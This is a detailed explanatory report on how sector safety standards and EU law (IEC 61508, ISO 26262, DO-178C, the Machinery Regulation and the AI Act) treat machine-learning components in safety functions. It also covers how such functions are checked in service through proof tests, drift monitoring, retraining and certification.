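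The architecture may still keep a car working after it loses a camera, which would be valuable in a vehicle that cannot simply stop. But the paper presents a concept without measurements and leaves verifying independence to future work. A useful first experiment would be to run the network on the same scenes with only the camera and then with only the lidar, and count how often both versions miss the same object. Until someone does this for the finished system, engineers have no basis for multiplying its branches' error rates or dividing an ASIL between them.

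## What do the rules in each sector allow today?

In every sector covered here, engineers assign the integrity level to a function, or to the equipment that performs it, not to a model by itself. Few of the rules directly address whether a model may perform a function at a given level, because most were written for software that people specify in advance. Some of the documents are law, but most are standards, which companies follow to satisfy a law, a regulator or a customer. The most recent ones are largely drafts and guidance, which are not binding.

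### One row in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part grades design techniques for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". Only one table row concerns AI, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

Engineers disagree about what the row covers. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, takes it as a general rule against AI above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) reads it the same way and lists the properties that AI may compromise, including correctness with respect to the specification, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a verifiable, testable design. Mary Ann Lundteigen's course text on IEC 61508, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, goes further, stating that the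 2010 edition does not permit AI.

According to *AI at work* (2021) and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, the row itself covers only fault correction. It would apply to a model that detected a failing pressure sensor at the gas-filled vessel and rearranged the shutdown logic around it, but not to a model that recognises obstacles on a railway. Another part of the standard describes AI as an efficient way to support supervision in a system with diverse channels.

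In Lundteigen's text, "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but designers may still use it if they justify the choice. The phrase "does not permit" is therefore too strong, even for fault correction.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but under it a model that recognises obstacles must still satisfy every other software requirement for its SIL. Those requirements assume an explicit specification, which a trained model lacks. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* concludes that learned components cannot directly meet the standards, regardless of the table. For the same reason, the lack of a recommendation at SIL 1 does not amount to approval.

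The check is a functional safety assessment, an independent review of whether the work meets the standard. The reviewer must be more independent at higher SILs, ranging from another person at the lowest to another organisation at the highest.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is in preparation. National committees received the draft software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), on 21 February 2025 and had until 16 May to vote. The headings of its clauses and Annexes A to H do not mention AI, although one annex covers systems configured by data and another covers software tools. The headings do not show what the new tables of techniques contain. Part 2, on hardware, reached the final-draft stage on 29 May 2026, according to IEC's register. The entry for part 1 gives 13 November 2026 as the end of voting and lists as a change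 a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability an element achieves. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

### Process plants

The process industry calls a safety function a safety instrumented function, and under IEC 61511 each one has its own SIL. In *AI and Functional safety*, a presentation to automation engineers, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect AI to become part of such a function only "in rare cases".

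In those cases, the presenters would add several steps to the IEC 61511 lifecycle. Engineers would decide what the AI does and how much autonomy it has, analyse the risks it introduces, and write a specification for its task. They would then prepare the data, train and test the model, and build it into an architecture with a backup. During operation, they would monitor inputs and outputs and decide when to retrain. Existing functional safety standards do not cover these steps, and the presenters leave open whether each belongs in IEC 61508 or IEC 61511. The presenters see more immediate uses for AI outside the safety function, such as finding conflicting assumptions in hazard analyses or classifying failure reports.

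Restrictions on ordinary programs already make AI models hard to implement. Lundteigen's text describes the safety manual for one ABB controller, which forbids loops in text-based programs that carry a SIL. Even a small neural network would be awkward to write under that rule, because it repeats the same multiplication over thousands of numbers.

IEC 61511 proposes functional safety assessments at five stages. The assessment before start-up and the periodic ones during operation are mandatory. According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically spend a few days preparing an assessment and one or two days on site, and they spot-check the main documents. That may be enough for shutdown logic that fits on a few pages, but it leaves hardly any time to examine a training set.

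### Rail

Railway engineers give each function a SIL and a tolerable hazard rate per hour. The main European standards are EN 50126 for the overall process, EN 50129 for safety-related electronic systems and EN 50716 (2023) for software. An independent assessor examines the safety evidence, as TÜV InterTraffic did for the Copenhagen Metro, and a public authority authorises the railway to operate.

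None of these standards gives a recognised way to qualify a deep neural network for a SIL function. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that the industry currently uses AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance. When regulated systems use models to make decisions, engineers choose types that people can read directly, such as decision trees. The paper's example, a 1991 expert system for interlocking, is a useful precedent for rule-based AI but not for a camera that looks for fallen trees.

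The newer documents address narrower questions. A 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, describes how to define the conditions in which a railway AI system may operate. A 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716 covers AI as a development aid. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Railway Applications* lists uses such as tracing requirements, prioritising tests and drafting documents.

### Road vehicles

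In cars, the ASIL belongs to a safety goal, and the requirements and elements beneath the goal inherit it. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, does not address AI specifically. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* counts it as the only safety standard that allows AI, because it contains no recommendation against AI. The Analog Devices engineer, writing before the second edition, draws the opposite conclusion that, because ISO 26262 does not address AI, the guidance in IEC 61508 would in theory apply.

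Neither inference is strong. ISO 26262 still prescribes methods for specifying, designing and testing software at each ASIL, and the absence of a ban does not help a neural network that cannot satisfy them. Car makers have instead turned to documents written for AI safety, especially ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which is a publicly available specification and not a full international standard.

ISO 26262 requires assessors to be more independent at higher ASILs, but they may still work for the car maker. In the European Union, a national authority must separately approve each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own compliance with federal safety standards.

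### Civil aviation

Aircraft engineers assign a function a development assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, and the software and electronics that implement the function get their levels from the function's level. A malfunction of the alert for taxiing aircraft would be minor, so the alert corresponds to level D, the second least strict. The certifying authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), makes the final decision.

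*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* describes DO-178C, the aviation software standard, as banning AI at high levels. DO-178C does not mention machine learning, so the ban is an effect of its other requirements. At the stricter levels, developers must trace code to written requirements and requirements to code, and nobody can trace an individual learned parameter to a requirement.

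EASA is developing a way to approve learned components. Its 2020 roadmap distinguished three levels of AI. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person, and at Level 3 it acts autonomously. The levels describe the AI's role in decisions and don't indicate how dependable those decisions must be, since even Level 1 advice could concern a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

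In March 2024, EASA issued the second version of a concept paper with guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The paper gives applicants a basis for discussing a project with the agency but has no legal force. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's standards, have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It is meant to address the gap that DO-178C leaves.

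### Nuclear power

British nuclear operators sort safety functions into categories A to C by importance and the equipment that performs them into classes 1 to 3. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not publish a list of permitted technologies. An operator has to justify the equipment in a safety case, and ONR judges whether the argument is good enough. An AI model could therefore, in principle, perform a safety function if ONR accepted the safety case for it.

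International standards are more discouraging for the most important functions. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* reads IEC 60880, the standard for software in category A functions, as excluding AI. IEC (2023) has since published IEC TR 63468, a technical report on AI in nuclear facilities. It gives example autonomy levels adapted from automated driving and proposes a structure for future AI standards.

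The recent British publications are guidance and research. ONR set out its AI strategy in April 2024, and in September 2024 it published a paper with the Canadian and American regulators on what to consider when developing AI systems for nuclear use. Adelard's framework, dated 4 March 2026, is a consultancy report for ONR, not a statement of what ONR will accept. It recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component, and it assumes that models no longer learn after deployment. If a model kept learning, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

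Adelard also warns that off-the-shelf products will probably contain more and more code written by language models. An operator who decides to keep AI out of a safety function could still buy a controller with AI-written software, and would need to ask the supplier how that software was developed and tested.

### Machinery, and when a part is a safety component

Machine builders give each safety function either a SIL under IEC 62061 or a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849-1. Under IEC 62061, each subsystem also has a "maximum SIL", which limits the functions it can support. IEC (2026) published the latest consolidated edition of IEC 62061 on 20 March. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) found that European machinery law and related standards did not consider machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour. They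 argue that fixed rules for choosing measures by SIL hardly work for AI, and that manufacturers should instead argue each case individually. An American technical report, *B11.TR10-2020*, offers non-binding guidance on AI in machinery safety, according to its StandICT.eu (2020) catalogue entry.

European law will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Under the regulation, a safety component is a physical or digital part, including software, that meets four conditions together:

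- its maker designed or intended it to perform a safety function
- its maker sells it separately
- its failure or malfunction endangers people
- the machine could run without it, or with an ordinary part in its place

A light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses the beam is a typical example. The press would still run without it.

Most products are presumed to meet the law's requirements if the manufacturer follows the harmonised standards. Learned safety components face a stricter check. An outside organisation called a notified body must assess them by one of three routes, as Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*. The notified body can assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, examine each unit, or examine a sample of the product and its documentation, after which the manufacturer controls production.

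The regulation applies this check to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Locherer and colleagues point out that this phrase could cover any model whose behaviour developed during training, or only a model that keeps changing after delivery. Under the second meaning, a fixed camera model that stops a robot near people would fall outside the special category for machine learning, although most designers would choose a fixed model for this job.

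### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Under the amended text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The Machinery Regulation requires both that the component is intended to perform a safety function and that its failure would be dangerous.

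The amendments come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its recitals, the old definition was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The new text therefore ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose. It also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, convenience, automation, quality control or performance optimisation.

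The exclusion does not apply to an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Such a system is a safety component whatever the provider calls it, so a supplier cannot avoid the law by selling a dangerous controller as an energy saver. The Omnibus has therefore mainly narrowed the first condition.

A safety component counts as a high-risk system only in some cases. A product's safety component is high-risk only if EU law also requires a third party to assess the product for health and safety reasons. For critical infrastructure, the Act lists safety components used in areas including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If the gas-filled vessel belonged to a public gas supply, a model that closed its shut-off valve would probably be in this group.

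What follows from high-risk status depends on the product:

- **Lifts, toys and medical devices:** The provider has to meet the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and testing. The notified body checks them together with the requirements of the product law, and may need access to the training data and the model. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where equivalent product rules can replace some of these duties.
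- **Cars, trains and aircraft:** Most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Its requirements have to come through each sector's own law. For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires certain future rules on AI safety components to take them into account.
- **Machinery:** Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that AI built into machinery is now also outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation. Locherer and colleagues describe a joint procedure under both laws, but their paper predates this change.

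The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. For the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's summary gives the same new dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that they will apply whether or not the supporting standards are ready. In general, systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A model that its developers update every few months could therefore come under them if retraining counts as such a change.

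### A yes-or-no category beside a graded scale

EU law divides components into safety components and others. Locherer and colleagues describe the SIL as the central element of the classical standards because it determines both the risk reduction and the rigour of the work. The legal category determines neither, so a model that stops a slow conveyor and one that stops a heavy press may both be safety components, even if the first function needs SIL 1 and the second SIL 3.

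The two systems can also differ on whether a component is relevant to safety at all. The perception component that offered hands-off driving on the wrong road had only a QM rating for malfunctions. Yet its error could injure people, so it would plausibly be a safety component under the AI Act. A supplier who assumes that a QM rating puts a component outside that legal category could therefore be wrong.

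The vessel's AI pressure controller is harder to classify. If it fails, the pressure rises, but the independent shutdown function then closes the valve. The definition does not specify whether to judge the danger with or without the other safeguards working. Engineers begin a hazard analysis by assuming those safeguards are absent, and on that basis the controller is a safety component. If the analysis includes the shutdown function, a controller failure mostly results in lost production.

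Both laws also refer to failure or malfunction, which may not cover a functional insufficiency, such as a camera model that misses a crouching worker. A regulator would probably still treat this as a failure, but the definitions leave it unclear.

The AI Act comes closest to an integrity target in its testing requirement. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand to suit the intended purpose. The Act gives no figures, so providers must choose them. A SIL could supply the figure for the complete function, but engineers would still have to derive the model's share of it.

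The notified body must then judge the result, but Locherer and colleagues doubt that the usual tests are suitable. For example, an assessor may check a sensor that detects people by placing a standard black cylinder in front of it. A model could learn to recognise the cylinder and still miss people. The researchers suggest that certifiers keep representative test data secret or follow a project closely during development. They also note that there may be too few notified bodies qualified for this work.

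The table shows the position in early October 2026.

| Sector | Scale, and what the level belongs to | AI under the rules in force | Who checks | Drafts and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | SIL 1–4, for a safety function | IEC 61508-3:2010 recommends against AI for fault correction at SIL 2–4; other learned functions must meet all the software requirements | Independent assessor | Third edition expected in early 2027; ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024); ISO/IEC TS 22440 in preparation |
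| Process plants | SIL 1–4, for a safety instrumented function | IEC 61511 has no steps for training or monitoring a model | Independent assessor, before start-up and periodically | As for general functional safety |
| Machinery | SIL or PL, for a safety function | Standards did not consider machine learning in 2022; the Machinery Regulation covers it from 20 January 2027 | Notified body for learned safety components from that date | EU requirements for AI in machinery to follow; B11.TR10 (2020, United States) |
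| Rail | SIL 1–4 with an hourly hazard rate, for a function | No recognised route for deep learning; current use is not safety-critical | Independent assessor and public authority | DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025); draft amendment to EN 50716 (2026) on AI as a development aid |
| Road vehicles | QM and ASIL A–D, for a safety goal and the elements beneath it | ISO 26262:2018 does not single out AI, but its software methods still apply | Assessor, who may work for the car maker; approval authority in the EU | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) |
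| Civil aviation | Levels E–A, for a function and the items that implement it | DO-178C does not name machine learning; its tracing requirements are a barrier at the stricter levels | Certifying authority | EASA concept paper (2024) and proposed rules (2025); work on ARP6983/ED-324 |
| Nuclear power (UK) | Categories A–C for functions, classes 1–3 for equipment | No list of permitted technologies; the operator must justify any AI in a safety case | ONR | Joint paper by the UK, Canadian and US regulators (2024); IEC TR 63468 (2023); Adelard's report for ONR (2026) |

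## How is the integrity of an AI-enabled function checked in service?

Whoever approves a safety function before start-up relies on assumptions about how often its parts fail, how often it has to act and the conditions it works in. The operating company has to keep checking those assumptions for as long as the equipment runs. Most of the usual checks have to be different for a trained model, because the model does not wear out but its surroundings change.

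### How plants check ordinary safety functions

The yearly test of the vessel's shut-off valve is a proof test, in which technicians operate a safety function to reveal hidden failures. *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes good practice for process plants. It covers maintenance, monitoring, change control, and methods for updating failure rates and test intervals.

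Test results help correct the original probability of failure on demand (PFD). Designers have to calculate it from generic reliability data, which may not match the new equipment. *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024) therefore proposes recalculating it as field experience accumulates. One valve yields very little data, so *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* groups comparable components, such as shutdown valves.

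Suppose a company has 50 valves of one type and assumes a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In three years of yearly tests, it should find two or three stuck valves, but it finds eight. That suggests a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The PFD of each valve rises from 0.009, in the SIL 2 band, to 0.027, in the SIL 1 band. The company can fit better valves, or it can test every three months, which would lower the PFD to about 0.007.

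The company also has to count demands on the shutdown function. With the AI pressure controller, the expected rate was 0.1 demands a year per vessel, so a company with 20 such vessels would expect two a year in total. Suppose it records six in the first year. If the assumed rate were correct, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time. If the true rate is 0.3 demands a year per vessel, the required PFD falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 range. The shutdown function may not meet this requirement even if it has passed every proof test. The company then has to find out whether the controller is failing more often or the operators are missing more alarms.

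Real records are often worse than these examples suggest. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) reported a survey that found field data of varying quality, failure classifications that did not always follow the standards, and no consistent procedure for adjusting test intervals. The survey is old, and SINTEF has since revised its guideline twice. But if operators struggled to keep good records for valves, we can't assume they will keep better ones for neural networks.

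### Proof tests for a model that does not wear out

A model with fixed parameters gives the same answer to the same image however long it has been in service. Technicians who replay stored images are therefore mostly testing what surrounds the model. They can find a damaged memory chip, corrupted parameters or the wrong software version. The last is a real danger, since IET warns that a maintainer may download a configuration meant for another machine.

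Replaying images bypasses the camera, so technicians also need a live test with a person-sized target. The live test can reveal a dirty lens, a camera knocked out of position, or a relay that no longer stops the machine.

Neither test reveals a harmful change in the surroundings. If a factory introduces dark overalls that the model handles badly, the model still gives perfect results on the stored images. To find the problem, the company needs new images from current conditions and people to label them. Supporting the original failure-rate claim again from these images alone takes as many independent trials as it did before deployment.

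The question of how often to repeat this check has a rough counterpart to the valve formula λT/2. Suppose harmful changes occur c times a year, each raises the PFD from p₀ to p₁, and a review every T years finds and corrects them all. A change then persists for an average of T/2 years, so if such changes are rare,

PFD ≈ p₀ + (cT/2)(p₁ − p₀)

With invented values of 0.005 for p₀, 0.1 for p₁ and one harmful change every five years, a yearly review gives a PFD of 0.0145 (SIL 1), while a review every three months gives 0.0074 (SIL 2).

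The formula is of limited use because nobody knows c. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from data on thousands of similar valves, but lighting, clothing and floor layout change differently at each site. It is probably more effective to require a new check whenever one of these changes, and to keep the calendar interval as a backup.

### Misses that leave no record

If the vessel's valve fails to close, the failure appears in the pressure record. But a camera system that misses a person logs the zone as empty, so if the person walks away unhurt, nobody knows that there was a demand on the system.

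Suppose the log for one year contains 400 stops. If the camera system misses 1% of the people who enter the zone, about four more entered without stopping the machine. The log would look the same if only 400 people had entered and the system had detected all of them.

The company therefore needs a second source of information, such as a switch on a gate, a laser scanner, or a person who reviews a sample of the video. If the scanner detects 200 entries and the camera system misses three of them, the camera system's estimated miss rate is 1.5%. The estimate is too low if both devices tend to miss the same people.

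The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests using a system's incident statistics as continuing evidence of its safety, and adding reported incidents to the test scenarios. The second use is more dependable because one reported near miss is enough to show that a scenario belongs in the tests, while a year without reports may only mean that nobody noticed the incidents that occurred.

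### Drift in the inputs

Data drift means that the inputs in service no longer follow the distribution of the training data. TR 5469 gives seasonal changes, different lighting and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as causes. Sometimes the mismatch exists from the start because the training data were incomplete, for example when the developers collected images only in summer.

Concept drift means the correct answer for a given input has changed. In an example from TR 5469, a model uses distance measurements to judge whether an operator is too close to a machine, and then someone increases the machine's speed. Suppose the machine used to stop in 0.5 seconds and now takes 0.9 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second used to cover 0.8 metres before it stopped and now covers 1.44 metres. A model that still treats 0.8 metres as a safe distance would stop the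 machine too late.

TR 5469's definition of concept drift includes a change in the input data, but in this example the inputs stay the same. A detector that checks only the inputs would therefore not detect the faster machine. The plant's usual change control should catch the problem, provided that whoever approves the new speed knows that the model depends on the old one.

The simplest drift detectors compare recent inputs with the training data, using measures such as image brightness or the values inside the neural network, and raise an alarm when the difference is too large to be chance. Separate limits for each quantity are easy to check but can miss unfamiliar combinations. For example, the model may have seen both dark scenes and wet floors in training, but never a wet floor in the dark. Other methods, such as the early drift detection method, track the model's errors. Errors are more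 relevant to safety than changes in the inputs, but detecting them requires the correct answers, which are rarely available in service.

### Why a drift alarm does not measure dangerous failures

Suppose a camera system guards a press and misses 1% of the people who enter the zone. The factory then fits new lamps, which change the brightness of every image. The drift detector raises an alarm at once, although the model may still miss only 1% of people. TR 5469 mentions this kind of drift, which changes the inputs without any apparent effect on the classification.

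Now suppose a few contractors arrive in dark overalls. They make up 1% of the people who enter the zone, and the model misses half of them. The overall miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%. If people appear in 2% of the images, the contractors appear in only one image in 5,000. That is probably too few to trigger a drift alarm, even though the function now gives the contractors little protection.

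An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but engineers cannot convert it into a PFD or PFH. They need a labelled sample from the new conditions to tell whether the function still meets its target. Meanwhile, the company can slow the machine, put up a fence or restore the old lighting.

The investigation should also establish the cause. IET points out that someone may be deliberately feeding the model biased data to influence its later decisions. Automatically retraining the model on recent inputs would then help the attacker.

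### Why retraining is a modification

When engineers change an ordinary safety program, they work out which parts the change can affect and retest them. If they correct a trip point in one module and can show that the other modules do not use it, they can limit the retesting.

Retraining rarely allows such a limit. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly change the resulting model, and concludes that any change to the data, algorithm or training process is likely to require complete revalidation. A related reason, according to TR 5469, is that developers cannot separate one learned behaviour from another. If they add images of dark overalls to correct one weakness, the new model may become worse at finding crouching people.

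For the camera at the press, engineers would have to repeat most of the original work:

- They test the model on the complete set of test images, and on new images of the conditions that prompted the change.
- They check the decision threshold and the number of detections needed to stop the press, because the new model's errors may cluster differently.
- They adjust and test any monitor that depends on the old model or its training data.
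- They measure how long the model takes to respond on the actual hardware.
- They test the complete function, from the camera to the stopped press.

When developers retrain a model to deal with changed data, IET requires them to carry out a safety impact assessment and revise the safety case.

If developers keep retraining the model until it passes the same test images, those images gradually become part of its development. A good score is then weaker evidence that the model will perform well on new images, so the developers need new test data from time to time.

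Configuration control has to cover everything that went into the model. Adelard lists the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the finished model. Without these records, engineers could not reproduce the approved model or tell how the next version differs from it.

A company that never retrains its model may still need to repeat the validation, because an update to another component or a change in the operating environment can make the original data unsuitable. For example, new camera firmware may produce images that look sharper to a person but are unlike any used to train or test the model. Security updates can cause the same problem, and IET advises applying them regularly while following the rules for assuring the system again after a change.

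Complete revalidation can be expensive enough to keep a known defect in service. If a correction takes six months to approve, people remain exposed to the old model's errors during that time. This delay is a good reason to plan the tests and automate them where possible before deployment, but it does not make a partly tested model safer than the old one. Adelard advises operators to consider the cost of such maintenance while they are developing the AI. It may be affordable only for systems with very few expected updates or changes in their environment. Complete revalidation would suit a camera inside a fenced robot cell much better than one on a public road.

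### Why continued learning undermines the evidence

A model that keeps learning in use changes continually, without the tests that normally follow a modification. According to TR 5469, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The original evidence, however good, therefore no longer describes the model in use.

Safety functions are also a poor source of training data. A camera that takes ten images a second produces about 315 million in a year. If people enter the danger zone only ten times in that year, nearly all the images show an empty zone. TR 5469 warns that continued reinforcement can overemphasise common data and neglect rare but critical conditions. Using the model's own outputs as training labels could worsen this imbalance, because each missed person would be labelled as an empty zone.

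Some models learn by trying different actions and observing the results. If such a model controls the vessel, an experiment with the pump can cause a demand on the shutdown function. TR 5469 describes random exploration as a danger when the learning system remains connected to a hazardous process.

There is also the legal question, raised by IET, of who is responsible for behaviour that a model learns after delivery. The supplier did not test that behaviour, and the user may have no means of testing it.

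A practical alternative is to collect data during operation, train a new version separately and install it only after the full tests. The company still benefits from operating experience, and the function always runs an approved model.

### Three devices that detect people

Companies already sell products that use AI in different ways to protect people near machines. NeuraSafe, from the Czech company Invanta, is a camera sensor. Visionary AI-Assist, from the German sensor maker SICK, combines a stereo camera with AI software. ADAR, from the Norwegian company Sonair, detects people with ultrasound. ADAR is a useful comparison because its certificate is detailed and does not mention AI.

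| | NeuraSafe | Visionary AI-Assist | ADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Stops a machine, prevents it from starting or warns the operator when a person is in the zone | Warns when people or objects are in the zone | Brings a machine to a safe state when a person, body part or hazardous object is in the zone |
| Level | SIL 1 | None; the camera's manual forbids use as a safety component | SIL 2 capable; PL d |
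| Role of AI | A neural network recognises people | Software recognises people | None mentioned in the certificate |
| What carries the integrity target | The sensor, but the announcement does not define the network's share | Not the AI; any required protection has to come from elsewhere | The sensor, as one element of a complete function |
| Assessor | TÜV | No safety certification claimed for the AI | exida |
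| Published performance data | None in the announcement | No integrity claim to support | Hardware failure rates, not a count of missed people |

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) describes NeuraSafe as the first camera sensor of its kind to receive functional safety certification. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade newspaper, names TÜV as the certifier. Brno Region's description of Invanta's sensor lists a camera, a computing unit with a neural network, and an electronic module that communicates with the machine. If the network alone decides whether a person is present, it is part of the safety function at usage level A1.

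The certificate could therefore be an important precedent, but only if it covers the network's ability to recognise people, and not just the electronics and the stop signal. Invanta's announcement gives neither a dangerous failure rate nor the range of people, clothing and lighting for which the claim holds. A buyer would need the assessment report and safety manual to find out.

Fraunhofer IKS, which has developed its own AI person detection, states in its white paper that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. NeuraSafe would be a counterexample, at least at the lowest integrity level, if its certificate covers the learned recognition.

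SIL 1 certification is not enough to call a workplace guarded by NeuraSafe truly safe, although another article in Technický týdeník claims it is. A device at the SIL 1 limit may fail dangerously once in 11.4 years, so a company with 50 of them could expect a dangerous failure about every 12 weeks. Most such failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if someone is in danger before the company discovers the fault. Even so, a machine that needs SIL 2 needs a safeguard rated higher than SIL 1.

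The available sales figures are not evidence of how often the system fails to detect people. Technický týdeník reports sales of more than 70 units, but these were NeuraSmart, the earlier product. Even with sales figures for the same model, estimating how often it misses people would require operating hours and a reliable way to count the misses.

The AI in SICK's product is not part of any certified safety function. Vollmuth, in *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution*, describes the product's person detection as reliable even under difficult conditions. SICK's *Visionary AI-Assist* describes the product as an assistance system that triggers warning messages. SICK's manual for the product's camera does not permit using the camera as a safety component. The product may well prevent accidents, but a company cannot use it to meet a SIL.

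### How to read the scope of a certificate

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for Sonair's sensor includes the details a buyer should look for. It describes the safety function in words and identifies the hardware as version 1.3.5 and the software as version 2.0.0. The safety manual is a mandatory part of the certification. Anyone who builds the sensor into a machine still has to calculate the PFH of the complete function, including the other components.

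The sensor's own PFH is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in about 760 years. This equals the 150 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours that, according to the certificate, the diagnostics do not detect. It does not include the chance that a working sensor fails to detect someone. The certificate addresses that separately by limiting the function to people and objects "larger than the device's detection capability".

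Such a limit is much harder to write for a trained model. An engineer can test whether an ultrasonic sensor detects an object of a given size, but a camera model may detect a tall person in a yellow jacket and miss an equally tall person in grey. Its certificate would need to specify the conditions in which the model works and how often it may still be wrong. It would also need to identify the exact model version, so a developer who retrained the model every month would soon have a version that the certificate didn't cover.

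A certificate for the electronics around a model can easily be mistaken for one for the model itself. LUIS Technology, a German maker of vehicle cameras, advertises a "safe AI camera" with a safe microcontroller, for which it cites ISO 26262, and functionally safe communication with the vehicle. These features help protect against faulty electronics and corrupted messages, but they do not show that the network recognises a crouching worker.

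Other tests do not use integrity levels. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* reports that in March 2025 a camera passed tests by the German accident insurer for the construction industry, which followed two sets of principles, GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. The result may be a good reason to choose the camera for an excavator, but a designer cannot use it as a SIL or PL in a safety calculation.

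In May 2026, the chip-design company Synopsys announced the first product certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The certified product is a circuit design that chip makers can build into their own products. It is for MACsec, a technology that protects data on a vehicle's internal Ethernet network. The testing company SGS TÜV Saar independently evaluated it. The product is not an AI driving system, though the headline of Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) could suggest that it is.

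In the stop-sign example, a late or altered image could prevent the car from braking in time. The Synopsys design is meant to keep the data intact and the timing predictable, but the model can still misread an image that arrives intact and on time. The certificate therefore supports a claim about the connection between the camera and the model, and the car maker still has to show that the model recognises the sign and that the car stops.

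## Does setting targets function by function miss hazards of the whole system?

Targets for individual safety functions miss any hazard that the analysts did not link to a function. For example, the perception component that offered hands-off driving on the wrong road was rated QM, which left the hazard without an ASIL. Some critics conclude that engineers need better ways to find the missing functions. Others doubt that the function is the right unit for AI and would instead make a safety case for the whole system.

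### What function-level targets do well

A function's target starts from a hazard. The vessel's shutdown function may fail on at most one demand in 500, and that limit is based on the burst, its causes and how often the company tolerates one. The limit does not depend on whether the function uses AI.

Engineers can also divide the target among suppliers. If the company allots a PFD of 0.0005 to the sensor, 0.0001 to the controller and 0.0014 to the valve, the shares add up to the required 0.002. Each supplier can then work on its own share without knowing much about the others' designs.

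A test can also clearly show that a function misses its target. Suppose a supplier claims a PFD below 0.01 for a camera function, and the function fails on 10 of 300 realistic demands. A function that met the target would fail 10 or more times in only about one in a thousand such tests, so the claim is almost certainly false. A claim that the overall risk is acceptable is harder to refute, because its defenders can usually point to some other safeguard.

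### When nobody can say what counts as a failure

Measuring a PFD requires recognising failures. Adelard doubts that this is always possible for an AI component. Developers often use AI for tasks that call for judgement, where there may be no single correct output, or for complex optimisation, where nobody knows the correct output. Good behaviour can also look like a failure. A system that plans a long sequence of actions may begin with a step so unusual that a monitor or operator stops it, although the plan would have worked.

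The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering training data. The training examples are the specification of a learned component, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on the model's outputs varying smoothly, which is hard to ensure for some algorithms. The examples can also specify the wrong thing. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

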